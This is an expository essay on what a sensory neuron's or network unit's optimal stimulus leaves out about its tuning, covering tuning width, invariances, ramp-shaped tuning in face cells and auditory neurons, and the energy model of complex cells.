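# What a neuron's or network unit's optimal stimulus leaves out about its tuning and its role in a code

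## What an optimal stimulus is and why one point cannot fix a response function

Physiologists have long described a sensory neuron by its optimal stimulus, the input that makes it respond most strongly (also called the preferred stimulus or most exciting stimulus). For example, one cell in a cat's visual cortex fires fastest for a vertical bar of light, and one fibre in the auditory nerve fires fastest for a tone of a particular pitch. Researchers describe units in artificial neural networks in a similar way, for instance with feature visualization, which generates an image that activates a unit strongly.

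Labeling a cell by its optimal stimulus is handy, but the label describes only one point on the cell's response function. Two cells can share an optimal stimulus and respond differently to every other stimulus.

Some vocabulary makes this exact. A unit is a single biological neuron, or a single element of an artificial network, whose activity is a number; for neurons the number is usually a firing rate in spikes (brief electrical impulses) per second. A stimulus is a list of numbers **x** = (x₁, …, xₙ), such as the brightness of every pixel in an image. The response function f assigns to each possible stimulus the unit's average response. DiMattina and Zhang (2013), in *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, a review of ways to choose stimuli while an experiment is running, define the optimal stimulus as

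**x*** = arg max f(**x**), over all **x** in X,

that is, the member of X at which f is largest. The function f belongs to the unit. The set X of allowed stimuli belongs to the experimenter, and this will turn out to matter.

Nobody can plot f over thousands of pixels, so physiologists usually vary one property, such as orientation, and hold the rest fixed. The resulting plot is a tuning curve, and the slopes on either side of its peak are its flanks. Parker and Newsome (1998), in *Sense and the Single Neuron*, call a neuron tuned if its response is strongest at one value or a narrow range of values and declines steadily on both sides.

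Many neurons also fire without a stimulus. This activity, measured with a blank screen or in silence, is the baseline. *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1959) reports rates of about 0.1 to 10 impulses per second in lightly anaesthetised cats. A low baseline hides suppression because a firing rate cannot go below zero. In many cells, Hubel and Wiesel could see light inhibit the firing only after they had raised it with another stimulus.

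The function f is defined as an average because the same stimulus gives a different response each time. Suppose two stimuli have true rates of 40 and 44 spikes/s and each stays on for half a second. The expected counts are 20 and 22. If the variance of the count equals its mean, which is a common rough assumption, each count scatters by about 4.5. After ten presentations of each stimulus, the difference between the mean counts is expected to be two spikes, with a standard error of about two. Near the top of a response function, where many stimuli do almost equally well, an experimenter may need a great many repeats to tell which is best.

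### From hand search to feature detectors

The early searches were done by hand. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres of a frog's optic nerve while they used a magnet to drag objects around the inside of a hemisphere in front of the eye. Earlier work had relied on spots of light, but this group wanted to include things a frog would eat or flee from. One class of fibre fired when a small dark object entered its receptive field (the patch of retina from which light can affect the cell), and most strongly when the object was about half as wide as the field. A dark square produced a good response when it moved corner first but none when it moved edge first. Waving a colour photograph of grass and flowers had no effect unless a fly-sized object moved separately across it. The group was tempted to call these fibres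 "bug perceivers".

Lettvin and colleagues described their method as first finding the stimulus that causes the largest activity, then finding which aspect of it matters, in the sense that changing everything else makes little difference. Dehghani (2026), in *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina*, links the second step to an older interest of two of the group, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, in how a nervous system recognises a form despite changes in its size or position. Lettvin and colleagues therefore looked beyond the maximum in this founding study, but they still named each fibre after the quality that excited it most and took the response to measure how much of that quality was present. They had considered measuring the response function properly but judged it hardly possible, reckoning that curvature alone would require at least every configuration of three spots, moving in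 a large variety of ways.

Hubel and Wiesel used a similar approach. When small spots of light were too weak a stimulus to map a cell, they changed the light's size, shape and orientation until the cell responded clearly. They recorded several hundred cells and based their account on 45, which they observed for two to nine hours each. One of these fired strongly to a vertical slit of light 1° wide and 8° long, but not at all to a horizontal slit or to a disc of light covering its whole receptive field.

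The physiologist Horace Barlow turned such findings into a general theory. In *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, Barlow (1969) proposed that each sensory neuron has a trigger feature and that its graded response signals the certainty that the feature is present. In his statistical version, the response grows with −log p, where p is the probability that the events at the receptors would have occurred without the feature. Recordings from the cat's retina somewhat resembled the calculated curves, although the real responses levelled off at about 100 impulses per second. *Single Units and Sensation* (Barlow, 1972) made the link between high firing and high certainty one of five "dogmas" about neurons and perception. In *The Feature Detector*, part of a book on perception, Mollon (1977) wrote that vertebrate senses contain neurons apparently designed to detect features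 that matter to the animal.

Barlow's proposal explains why the optimal stimulus is treated as so informative. If a weaker response means weaker evidence for the same feature, then anyone who knows the feature knows much of what every response means. Barlow saw the difficulty in his 1969 account, where the central puzzle was how a recogniser avoids responding to incidental stimuli that share some features with its pattern. That puzzle concerns the response function away from its peak.

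### Four units with one optimum

A toy case shows how much units with the same optimal stimulus can differ in their responses to other stimuli. Every stimulus is an arrow of length 1 in a plane, with coordinates (x, y). Here x can represent the amount of some striped pattern and y the amount of another pattern, so (−1, 0) is the first pattern with light and dark swapped. The four units below all have the same optimum, (1, 0), and the same peak of 40 spikes/s.

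| Unit | Response function | (1, 0) | 45° away | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-wave | 40·max(x, 0) | 40 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Sharp | 40·exp(10(x − 1)) | 40 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Raised | 20 + 20x | 40 | 34 | 20 | 0 |
| Squared | 40x² | 40 | 20 | 0 | 40 |

When the stimulus is turned by 45 degrees, the sharp unit nearly stops responding, while the raised unit's response falls by only six spikes/s. The units differ in tuning width, which is how far a stimulus can move from the optimum before the response falls by a stated amount. Vilankar and Field (2017), in *Selectivity, hyperselectivity, and the tuning of V1 neurons*, treat the drop-off as a second kind of selectivity, unrelated to which stimulus is best. On Barlow's reading, the four responses at 45 degrees would represent four different degrees of certainty about one feature, and we cannot tell from the optimum which of them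 is right.

The squared unit also fires at its full rate at (−1, 0), so it has a second optimum. Its response is invariant to swapping light and dark. An experimenter who found (1, 0) and stopped would have no reason to suspect either property.

The raised unit differs from the rest in its responses below baseline. If (0, 0) stands for a blank screen, its formula gives a baseline of 20 spikes/s, so every stimulus with a negative x suppresses it, and (−1, 0) silences it. The half-wave unit is also silent at (−1, 0), but it was already silent for the blank screen.

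Most of the units also differ in average response. If every direction is equally common, the sharp unit averages about 5 spikes/s, the half-wave unit about 13, and the raised and squared units 20 each. The raised and squared units also share their whole response distribution (how often each response level occurs). If θ is the angle from the optimum, the raised unit's response is 20 + 20 cos θ, and the squared unit's is 40 cos² θ, which equals 20 + 20 cos 2θ. As θ goes once round the circle, each response level occurs as often in one unit as in the other. But swapping light and dark in their shared optimal stimulus reduces the raised unit's response from 40 spikes/s to 0 and leaves the squared unit's at 40.

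The slope of the response function also varies. A 5-degree turn away from the optimum lowers the half-wave unit's response by 0.15 spikes/s, while the same turn starting from 45 degrees lowers it by 2.6 spikes/s. Fisher information, a measure of how precisely a response separates nearby stimuli, quantifies this difference.

Response functions can take more shapes when there are more than two dimensions. DiMattina and Zhang describe units whose best stimuli form a ridge, because the response does not depend on at least one dimension, and saddle-shaped functions in which one stimulus is a maximum along one dimension and a minimum along another. An experimenter who varied only the dimension with the maximum would record an ordinary tuning curve.

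### Searching a space too large to cover

Even ten pixels with ten brightness levels each make ten billion images, and showing them all at one image a second would take about 300 years. In a hand search, the experimenter narrows the options by relying on hunches. The simplest alternative is to show a large set of images and keep the one that evokes the highest response, though that response may fall well short of the highest possible.

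Closed-loop methods use a neuron's responses to choose the next stimuli. In hill-climbing, a computer perturbs the current stimulus at random, correlates the perturbations with the changes in firing, and moves the stimulus in the direction that increased firing. Such a search can get stuck at a local maximum. A genetic algorithm starts from many scattered stimuli, lets each survive with a probability proportional to the firing it evokes, and recombines and mutates the survivors. DiMattina and Zhang cite its success with three-dimensional shapes in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, where most shapes evoke little firing and exhaustive testing is not feasible.

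Recording time limits any search done on the animal itself. In *Inception Loops Discover What Excites Neurons Most Using Deep Predictive Models* (2019), Walker, Sinz and colleagues avoided this limit by searching in a digital twin, a neural network trained to predict the responses of recorded neurons. They recorded more than 2,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of each of five mice while showing 5,000 natural images, and fitted the network overnight. They then ran gradient ascent for 150 neurons per mouse. Starting from a random image, they computed how the predicted response would change with each pixel, adjusted all the pixels to increase the response, and repeated these steps until it stopped rising. On later days they showed the finished images to the same neurons, with average brightness and contrast equalised.

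To compare synthesis with ranking, Walker and Sinz also screened 5,000 fresh natural images in one mouse, cropped and adjusted to match the synthetic ones. The model predicted that, on average, only two of them (0.04 per cent) would reach three quarters of the response to the synthetic image. When they tested each neuron's best natural image in the animal, 114 of 150 neurons fired more to the synthetic one, 52 of them by a statistically significant margin. But 11 neurons fired significantly more to the natural image, so the search had not found the optimum for those. Different random starts led to much the same image, which is some evidence that the search was not stopping at local maxima within the model. For real neurons, DiMattina and Zhang point out that no experiment can conclusively prove that a stimulus is the best of all.

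### The optimum and the experimenter's limit

The units in the four-unit example share a peak of 40 spikes/s at (1, 0) only because every arrow has length 1. Without that limit, (1, 0) is no longer optimal for any of them. At (2, 0), the half-wave unit gives 80 spikes/s, the raised unit 60 and the squared unit 160. The sharp unit's formula gives about 880,000, which is far beyond what a neuron can fire.

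A theorem by DiMattina and Zhang generalizes this point to one class of networks. Suppose activity passes through layers from the inputs to the unit, each element's output rises whenever its summed input rises, no layer has more elements than the one before it, and the matrices of connection weights are non-degenerate, meaning that no layer's connections duplicate or cancel one another. Then f has no peak in the interior of X, so the optimum must lie on the boundary of the allowed stimuli.

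The argument uses the gradient, the list of rates at which the response changes with each input. At an interior peak, all these rates would be zero. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of the weight matrices and the slopes of the elements' input-output curves. The slopes are all positive, and under the conditions on layer size and degeneracy, the matrices never turn a non-zero vector into zero. The gradient is therefore never zero, so inside the allowed set some small change to the stimulus always raises the response, and any optimum must lie on the edge. If the experimenter caps the total power, Σxᵢ² ≤ E, the optimum uses all the power available. Consistent with this, many visual, auditory and touch neurons fire more as contrast increases.

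The limit can affect the pattern of the optimum as well as its strength. For example, a unit that responds to 3x + y has its optimum at about (0.95, 0.32) under the power limit x² + y² ≤ 1. If the experimenter allows x and y each to range from −1 to 1, as with pixels on a screen, the optimum is (1, 1). The two optima differ in direction by about 27 degrees, although the unit is the same.

The theorem's conditions exclude many networks. For example, a unit that subtracts one S-shaped function of a single input from a shifted copy of it can respond most to an intermediate value, but the theorem does not apply because the hidden layer has two elements for one input. A brain whose layers grow wider may still meet the conditions, since the theorem concerns only the functional network that links the inputs to the unit under study. The theorem is also compatible with orientation tuning curves that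 peak at, say, vertical, because orientation is computed from many inputs and the theorem applies to the inputs themselves.

### What an optimum does establish

Despite their reservations, DiMattina and Zhang defend the optimal stimulus as an "intuitive first-pass description" of a unit that nobody has a good model of. It shows that the unit responds to something and how strongly it can respond under a stated limit, so every other response can be compared with that maximum. It also gives experimenters a starting point. Physiologists recording from auditory nerve fibres, for example, look for the best frequency before doing much else.

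Finding the peak of a response function can also refute a theory, if the optimum is well tested. Standard models of V1 imply that the best stimulus is a Gabor patch, a small set of stripes that fades out at the edges. In one mouse, Walker and Sinz found that 131 of 150 neurons fired more to the synthetic image than to the best Gabor patch. The difference was significant for 93 of them, while only two neurons fired significantly more to the patch. The synthetic images had corners, checkerboards and curved strokes.

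The strongest argument for the optimum applies to units that pass a weighted sum of their inputs through a rising curve. Under a power limit, the optimum of such a unit has the same pattern as its weights, so the experimenter only has to measure the curve. The half-wave, sharp and raised units all work this way, but neurons in mouse V1 seem not to. Walker and Sinz compared each synthetic image with the neuron's linear receptive field, the set of pixel weights that best predicts its responses as a weighted sum. When both were shown as pictures, 569 of 750 neurons fired more to the synthetic image. The difference was significant for 228 of them, while ten neurons fired significantly more to the linear receptive field. But when used as weights, the synthetic images predicted the neurons' responses less well than the linear receptive fields did.

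## How fast the response falls away from the peak, and units with no peak in the natural range

Physiologists often describe how fast the response falls away from a peak with one number, the tuning width. A common choice is the half-width at half-height, the distance from the optimum to the point where the response has dropped by half. In the four-unit example, this is about 21 degrees for the sharp unit, 45 for the squared unit, 60 for the half-wave unit and 90 for the raised unit. A width is hard to interpret without the baseline from which height was measured. The raised unit, for example, fires at 20 spikes/s for a blank screen, and measuring height from that rate instead of from zero reduces its half-width to 60 degrees.

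Theorists often model a single-peaked tuning curve as a Gaussian,

f(x) = A·exp(−(x − x*)² / 2σ²),

where A is the peak response and σ is the width. At a distance of one σ the response is 61 per cent of A, and it reaches half of A at 1.18σ. For example, a cell with a peak of 40 spikes/s and a σ of 20 degrees fires at about 24 spikes/s when a bar is 20 degrees off its optimum, and at about 5 when the bar is 40 degrees off. The width also affects how precisely the cell's response separates similar stimuli.

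The width of any smooth peak can be defined from its curvature. Close to the top, the response at distance d is roughly A − ½cd², where the curvature c measures how sharply the curve bends, and the width is √(A/c). For a Gaussian, c = A/σ², so this width equals σ. However, it describes the curve only near the peak. The curve A/(1 + d²/2σ²) has the same height and curvature as the Gaussian, but with A = 40 spikes/s, its response at a distance of 3σ is 7 spikes/s, compared with 0.4 for the Gaussian. An experimenter who tested only stimuli close to the optimum could not tell the two curves apart.

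### Narrow in one direction, broad in another

With many stimulus dimensions, each direction can have its own curvature. The Hessian, H, holds all of them. It is a square table of second derivatives, with ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ in row i and column j. At a peak inside the allowed set the first derivatives are zero, so after a small step **d** the response is

f(**x*** + **d**) ≈ A + ½ **d**ᵀH**d**.

H has n eigenvectors at right angles to one another, each with an eigenvalue that is zero or negative at a peak. If we write the eigenvalue as −λᵢ, then λᵢ is the curvature along that eigenvector's direction and √(A/λᵢ) is the width. Where λᵢ is zero, small steps along that direction leave the response nearly unchanged, so the direction is an invariance, at least close to the peak.

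Suppose a unit responds to two features, x and y, with f = 40·exp(−½(x²/0.1² + y²/1²)). A step of 0.2 from the peak along x cuts the response from 40 to about 5 spikes/s, while the same step along y only cuts it to about 39. Experimenters could therefore correctly measure the unit as sharply or broadly tuned, depending on whether they varied only x or only y.

A peak tends to look broad when sliced in an arbitrary direction. The average curvature along a random direction is the mean of all the λᵢ. Suppose a unit with 100 input dimensions has a width of 0.1 along three of its eigenvectors and is flat along the other 97. The average curvature is then 3 per cent of the sharpest, which corresponds to a width of about 0.6.

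The formula needs a correction when the optimum lies on the edge of the allowed set, as in DiMattina and Zhang's theorem, because the first derivatives are not zero there. If every stimulus has length 1, the only possible steps are rotations, and turning **x*** towards a perpendicular direction **u** gives a curvature of **x***ᵀ∇f − **u**ᵀH**u**, where ∇f is the gradient. At the half-wave unit's optimum, H is zero because the response there is linear in x, but the gradient term is 40, which gives a width of one radian, or 57 degrees. All of this fall-off comes from fixing the stimulus power, which means that adding some of the second pattern requires removing some of the first.

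### Mapping the surroundings of a peak in monkeys

*Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream* (Wang and Ponce, 2022) treats classic tuning curves as slices through a higher-dimensional surface, the tuning landscape, and maps that surface around the peak. The ventral stream is the chain of visual areas that runs from V1 through V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT). Wang's doctoral thesis, *Charting the Landscape of Ventral Stream Neural Code on Generative Image Manifolds* (2023), includes this work and describes recordings from V1, V4 and posterior IT in two monkeys.

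The experiment began with a closed-loop search. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted lists of numbers, which a generative network turned into images, until it found a strongly activating image, the prototype. Wang and Ponce then recorded responses to images around the prototype in the network's space.

To describe the resulting maps, Wang fitted them with a Kent function, a bump on the surface of a sphere that can be round or oval. Apart from a constant baseline, it has the form

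a·exp(κ cos θ + β(u² − v²)),

where θ is the angle from the peak and u and v are small steps along the long and short axes of the bump. The number κ sets how sharp the bump is and β how elongated. Near the top, the widths work out at 1/√(κ − 2β) and 1/√(κ + 2β) radians, so a peak with κ = 4 and β = 1 is 41 degrees wide along one axis and 23 along the other. Wang measured overall width by the volume under the surface, which cannot separate a round peak from a long, thin one of the same height and volume.

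The neurons had smooth, bell-shaped tuning that extended over a very wide range of image changes. The bell shape close to the prototype is unsurprising, since any smooth function curves downwards around an isolated maximum. The width of the tuning is more informative, because a neuron could have had a narrow peak surrounded by irregular bumps.

The peaks also became sharper from V1 to IT, and the searches took longer. By modelling these trends, Wang and Ponce inferred that neurons in higher areas have a higher intrinsic feature dimensionality, meaning that more independent features of the image affect their responses. The random-slice calculation makes this plausible. If the unit with 100 dimensions were sharply tuned along 30 of them instead of three, an average slice would have ten times the curvature, its width would fall from about 0.6 to 0.2, and a search would have to optimize more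 features.

Wang and Ponce concluded that a visual neuron's response is best described as a distance from its prototype. That description works well when the stimuli surround the peak. In a later study, *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy*, they compared searches that reached high activity with searches that did not. After successful searches, 178 of 342 significantly modulated tuning curves (52 per cent) were bell-shaped and 41 (12 per cent) were ramps, rising or falling across the whole tested range. After unsuccessful ones, only 26 of 103 (25 per cent) were bells and 37 (36 per cent) were ramps. The share with neither shape hardly changed, at 36 and 39 per cent, so the unsuccessful searches probably did not just produce messier curves. Whether an experimenter sees a bell or a ramp depends partly on where the images lie relative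 to the neuron's peak.

### Face cells that respond most to impossible faces

When a tuning curve is monotonic, meaning it only rises or only falls, the "optimal stimulus" is just one end of the tested range. If the experimenter extends the range, the optimum may move too.

In *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe* (2009), Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone found many curves like this in the middle face patch, a small region of IT where almost all cells respond more to faces than to other objects. They showed monkeys cartoon faces with 19 adjustable features, such as the distance between the eyes, the size of the irises and the face's height-to-width ratio. Each feature had 11 values, and all 19 changed at random every 117 milliseconds. Of 272 cells, 90 per cent responded to changes in at least one feature, and those cells responded to 2.8 features on average.

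Sixty-two per cent of the significant tuning curves peaked at one end of the range, compared with the 18 per cent expected if peaks had been spread evenly over the 11 values. Two thirds of these curves had their minimum at the other end, and those were on average almost straight lines. The ends of the range were at or beyond the limits of real faces, so for many of these cells the best stimulus in the experiment was a face that does not occur in nature. The eyes could nearly merge or touch the edges of the face, and the most extreme proportions were outside those of any living primate.

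Extreme values follow, on average, the largest changes in the picture, but this probably doesn't explain why they worked well, since only seven of 514 tuned features showed a significant interaction between one value and the next. Freiwald and colleagues also considered whether strange features simply attract attention. Most curves ran from a minimum at one end of the range to a maximum at the other, whereas attention should have produced strong firing at both ends, since very close and very distant eyes are equally odd.

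The rest of the face affected the steepness of these ramps. In 49 cells, Freiwald and colleagues varied one feature with the others fixed, then varied it again with the other parts of the face removed. Fourteen cells lost their tuning. In the remaining 35, the curve kept roughly the same shape but was 2.2 times as steep, on average, when the whole face was present. A ramp measured with an isolated pair of eyes would therefore understate how strongly the response changes with the same eyes in a whole face.

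These results led the group to criticise the "critical feature" approach, which characterises an IT cell by the simplest stimulus that still evokes its maximal response. For a middle face patch cell, this would be a face with every relevant feature at its best value. Such an image cannot show which features the cell is tuned to and which only need to be present in some form.

### An axis through face space

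A cell that responds to several features in a graded way may have an axis, a single direction in the space of faces along which its response changes. Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, tested this idea with realistic faces. They marked 58 landmarks on each of 200 photographs and separated the shape of the face (where the landmarks lie) from its appearance (what remains after the landmarks are warped to standard positions). They kept the 25 dimensions of shape and the 25 of appearance that varied most, so 50 numbers defined a face, with the average face at zero.

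They drew 2,000 faces from this space and showed them to two monkeys while recording 205 cells, 106 in the middle face patches and 99 in the anterior medial patch, a later stage. They found each cell's axis by averaging the faces, weighting each face by the number of spikes it evoked. Responses in both regions rose steadily along this axis from one extreme to the other. The middle patches responded mostly to shape and the anterior patch mostly to appearance.

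The simplest version of the axis model is an equation,

r = **c**·**f** + c₀,

where **f** lists the 50 face measurements, **c** points along the cell's axis and c₀ is a constant. If it holds, a change in **f** at right angles to **c** should leave the response r unchanged. There are 49 such directions for every cell, as Tsao pointed out in Caltech's announcement of the work. To test this prediction, Chang and Tsao estimated a cell's axis during the recording, generated 144 new faces on a grid that varied along the axis and along one perpendicular direction, and showed them to the same cell. In 22 cells, the variation in response along perpendicular directions was on average 8.5 per cent of the variation along the axis.

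The rival account was an exemplar model, in which each cell has a favourite face and its response falls with distance from that face. Some cells in the anterior patch fired to only a few faces, which seemed to support this model, but their tuning too was nearly flat in directions perpendicular to the axis. Their responses rose very steeply along the axis, so only faces near one end evoked much firing. In 32 cells, the axis model with a curved input-output function predicted 57 per cent of the variance in responses to new faces, and the exemplar model predicted 42 per cent. Noise in the recordings limited any model to about 71 per cent.

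Chang and Tsao also used the equation in the other direction, estimating the 50 measurements of a face from the firing of all 205 cells by linear regression. They left each face out of the regression used to reconstruct it. When they compared the estimate with 40 candidate faces, the nearest was the right one about 75 per cent of the time, against 2.5 per cent by chance. They had recorded the cells one after another, so the decoding was not tested against noise that neighbouring cells share. Its accuracy shows that the information is available to a linear readout, but not that the brain uses one.

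Face cells may seem to have axes, while other ventral-stream neurons have peaks, because the peaks of face cells lie far outside the range of real faces. Suppose real faces are typically one unit from the average face, and a cell has Gaussian tuning with a σ of 3 units and a peak of 40 spikes/s five units from the average. Moving from one unit below average to one unit above along the line to the peak raises the response from 5 to 16 spikes/s. Moving one unit sideways from the average face lowers it only from 10.0 to 9.4, so within the natural range this cell would look like an axis cell.

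Chang and Tsao's comparison does not exclude a cell with a distant peak, because they restricted the optimal face in the fitted exemplar model to less than twice the average distance of real faces. They did rule out peaks among ordinary faces, which was the view they set out to test. A model with a distant peak and an axis model predict nearly the same responses to real faces. They differ in the optimal stimulus, which the axis model lacks unless someone limits the range of faces.

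### Challenges to the axis account

In a commentary on Chang and Tsao's paper, Rossion and Taubert (2017) rejected the claim that the pair had "cracked the code" of individual face recognition. They argued that researchers had long proposed that populations of cells encode faces, and that the alternative, one neuron per face, was a straw man. This objection concerns the novelty of the result more than the recordings. The exemplar model that Chang and Tsao tested was less extreme than one neuron per face, since its units give graded responses to every face.

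More seriously, a cell's axis seems to depend on what the animal is looking at. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* reports face cells' responses to many faces and other objects, with each image described by the activity of a layer of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. A cell with one fixed axis should have the same axis for faces and objects, but the two were uncorrelated. The object axes consistently pointed towards the part of the space that contains faces, which would help a cell detect a face, while the face axes pointed in more varied directions. The face axis matched the object axis at first, then changed direction about 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared.

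The conclusion of Vinken, Prince and colleagues in *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific* seems to conflict with this. They found graded responses to hundreds of non-face objects in and around the face patches, and these responses predicted how strongly a cell favoured faces. Both results can hold if the object axis governs how much a cell prefers faces to objects, and the later face axis governs its responses to differences between faces. Either way, responses still ramp within the set of faces, but one list of 50 weights does not describe a cell's response to every picture at every moment.

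Responses can also depend on whether the animal has seen a face before, which the face's position in a space of shape and appearance does not include. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* notes that earlier work on the axis code had used only unfamiliar faces. It reports that familiar faces evoked weaker responses on average at long delays, although the responses still varied widely from face to face.

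### Neurons whose best sound delay exceeds the width of the head

A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right one, and mammals use this delay to locate low-frequency sounds. The size of the head physically limits the natural range of delays. For a head 5 cm wide, the longest delay is about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second), the time sound takes to cross it.

McAlpine, Jiang and Palmer (2001), in *A neural code for low-frequency sound localization in mammals*, found that neurons tuned to lower sound frequencies had their peaks at longer delays between the ears, many of them longer than the animal's head can produce. The neurons were in the guinea pig's inferior colliculus, an auditory centre in the midbrain. Whatever the neuron's best frequency, the steepest part of its curve lay close to zero delay, where the sound is straight ahead, so natural sounds fell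 mostly on the flank. McAlpine and colleagues proposed that the brain locates these sounds by the activity of two broad channels, one in each half of the brain, rather than by a set of neurons with peaks spread over the natural delays, each standing for one direction.

A peak inside the natural range would be of little use at low frequencies. One cycle of a 250 Hz tone lasts 4,000 microseconds, so natural delays of up to 150 microseconds either way cover less than a tenth of a cycle. Suppose a unit's response follows a cosine of the delay, varying between 0 and 40 spikes/s. If it peaked at zero delay, its response would vary only between 39.4 and 40 spikes/s over the natural range, and would be the same for matching positions on the left and right. If it peaked an eighth of a cycle away, at 500 microseconds, its response would rise steadily from 30 to 37 spikes/s across that range. At 1,000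 Hz, an eighth of a cycle is only 125 microseconds, so a peak at the same phase would fall inside the range.

Such a neuron does have a peak, and an experimenter can reach it with headphones. But the label "tuned to 500 microseconds" would mislead if it suggested that the neuron signals a sound source at the position that produces that delay, because no position produces it.

### Why a ramp might be better than a peak

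In *Maximally Informative Stimuli and Tuning Curves for Sigmoidal Rate-Coding Neurons and Populations*, McDonnell and Stocks (2008) considered units whose response keeps rising with stimulus strength. They derived the tuning curve that conveys the most information about the stimulus on average, assuming low noise. If the variance of the spike count is proportional to its mean, the best curve is T = F², where T is the response as a share of its maximum and F is the proportion of stimuli weaker than the current one. The unit fires at a quarter of its maximum for the median stimulus and at 81 per cent for one stronger than nine tenths of the others. It reaches its maximum only at the very top of the range, so on this theory a unit well adapted to ordinary stimuli would have an extreme stimulus as its optimum.

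Salinas (2006), in *How Behavioral Constraints May Determine Optimal Sensory Representations*, asked why a unit should have a ramp-shaped tuning curve. In the model, a few noisy sensory units drive a larger number of motor units through weighted sums, and each motor unit has a target curve that relates its activity to the stimulus. The best sensory tuning curves are those whose weighted sums can most closely reproduce the targets.

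Without noise, the smallest possible error with n sensory units is

1 − (μ₁ + … + μₙ)/M,

where M is the number of stimuli and the μs are the n largest eigenvalues of the correlation matrix of the target curves. These eigenvalues sum to M when all stimuli are equally common. If the targets resemble one another, a few eigenvalues make up most of the total and a few sensory units are enough. With a single unit, the best tuning curve is the first principal component of the targets, which is the shape they most have in common.

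Salinas then searched numerically for the best sets of two, four and eight sensory curves. The best curves had peaks when the targets were oscillating curves and were ramps when the targets rose or fell steadily. Changing how often each stimulus occurred never produced ramps on its own. Demanding more accuracy for some stimuli than for others did not produce them either, because in the model's equations this is the same as making those stimuli more common.

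The behavioural argument is that some stimulus properties have a built-in direction. A louder sound or a stronger touch is more likely to call for action, whereas no orientation of a bar is more urgent than any other. Depth is a mixed case, because near and far objects call for opposite eye movements, while an object at the fixation point may call for many different actions. With targets of this kind, the model produced a mixture of peaks, ramps and peaks on top of ramps, similar to what physiologists have found in V4.

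Salinas applied the same reasoning to tuning width. Bat neurons tuned to the delay of a sonar echo have broader tuning curves when their best delay is longer. The model reproduces this pattern if the bat must manoeuvre faster as it closes in on a moth. With uneven stimulus probabilities alone, the model produced only weak widening, and only when noise was high.

The sound-delay neurons fit this argument well, since sounds on the left and right require turning the head in opposite directions. But Salinas did not measure the targets. The model shows what tuning would suit a given set of actions. Salinas acknowledged that the match between ramp-shaped outputs and ramp-shaped inputs may seem obvious in retrospect.

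That explanation fits face cells less well, because it is hard to think of an action that grows steadily with the distance between someone's eyes. Chang and Tsao gave a different reason, based on simulated networks that had to identify one face out of 200. They compared axis units, whose responses rise steadily along one direction in face space, with distance units, which measure how far a face is from a preferred face. With 200 input units and no added noise, distance units did better in spaces of few dimensions, and the two types were about equally good above six. Axis units did better above three dimensions when there were only ten input units, or 200 with a lot of noise. A distance unit is most useful near its preferred face, and in a space of many dimensions most faces are far from all ten preferred faces.

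## Different stimuli that drive a unit as strongly as its optimum

An ideal axis cell responds equally to all faces at the same position along its axis, however much they differ in the other 49 dimensions. These faces form a level set of the response function,

Ω(c) = {**x** in X : f(**x**) = c},

which contains every allowed stimulus that evokes the response c. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, use level sets to generalize the idea of invariance. Any change that turns one member of the set into another leaves the unit's response the same.

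Every unit gives the same response to an enormous range of stimuli. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 adjustable numbers, and fixing both its power and the unit's response removes only two degrees of freedom. If the half-wave unit from the four-unit example had many input dimensions, every stimulus 32 degrees from its optimum would evoke 85 per cent of its peak response, and twenty such stimuli could all lie 45 degrees from one another. This unit only measures how much of one pattern a stimulus contains. Units with more interesting invariances respond almost maximally to stimuli that are much further apart.

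### Simple and complex cells

The textbook example comes from cat V1, where Hubel and Wiesel distinguished simple cells from complex cells. Both types respond best to stripes of a particular orientation and width, but they differ in their sensitivity to phase, the position of the stripes within one cycle of light and dark. Shifting the stripes by 180 degrees swaps light and dark, and shifting them by 360 degrees restores the original pattern.

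A simple cell behaves roughly like the half-wave unit. It has one filter, a set of weights shaped like a Gabor patch, and fires when the filter's output is positive. In the energy model, the standard model of a complex cell, the cell adds the squared outputs of two such filters that are a quarter of a cycle apart in phase. If φ is the phase of the stripes relative to the first filter, the cell's response is 40 cos² φ + 40 sin² φ, which equals 40 spikes/s at every phase.

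| Response (spikes/s) | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cell | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First filter, squared | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Second filter, squared | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Complex cell (sum of the squares) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The squared unit from the four-unit example is therefore half of a complex cell. The complete cell has a circle of optimal stimuli, one for each phase. It is still selective, because stripes at right angles to the preferred orientation produce little output from either filter.

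Real complex cells are probably not perfectly invariant to phase. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell pools several simple cells with different preferred phases, and if some inputs are stronger, the cell will respond slightly more to one phase. Suppose the response is 36 + 4 cos φ spikes/s, where φ is the phase. It never drops below 32 spikes/s, or 80 per cent of the peak, but it has only one maximum, at a phase of zero. Gradient ascent will end there from practically any starting point and return a single Gabor patch, as it would for a simple cell. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, use this case to argue that the set of images that strongly drive a unit reveals more about its function than the best image does.

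### Flat directions around the optimum

One way to find invariances is to start at the optimum and look for the directions in which the response changes least. Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the analysis and interpretation of inhomogeneous quadratic forms as receptive fields*, developed this method for units whose response is a quadratic function,

g(**x**) = ½**x**ᵀH**x** + **b**ᵀ**x** + c.

Their examples came from a model of V1 that learned from views through a small window as it moved, turned and zoomed over natural photographs. For each unit, they computed the best stimulus of a fixed length and the transformations of that stimulus that changed the response least. They then tested which of these invariances were statistically significant.

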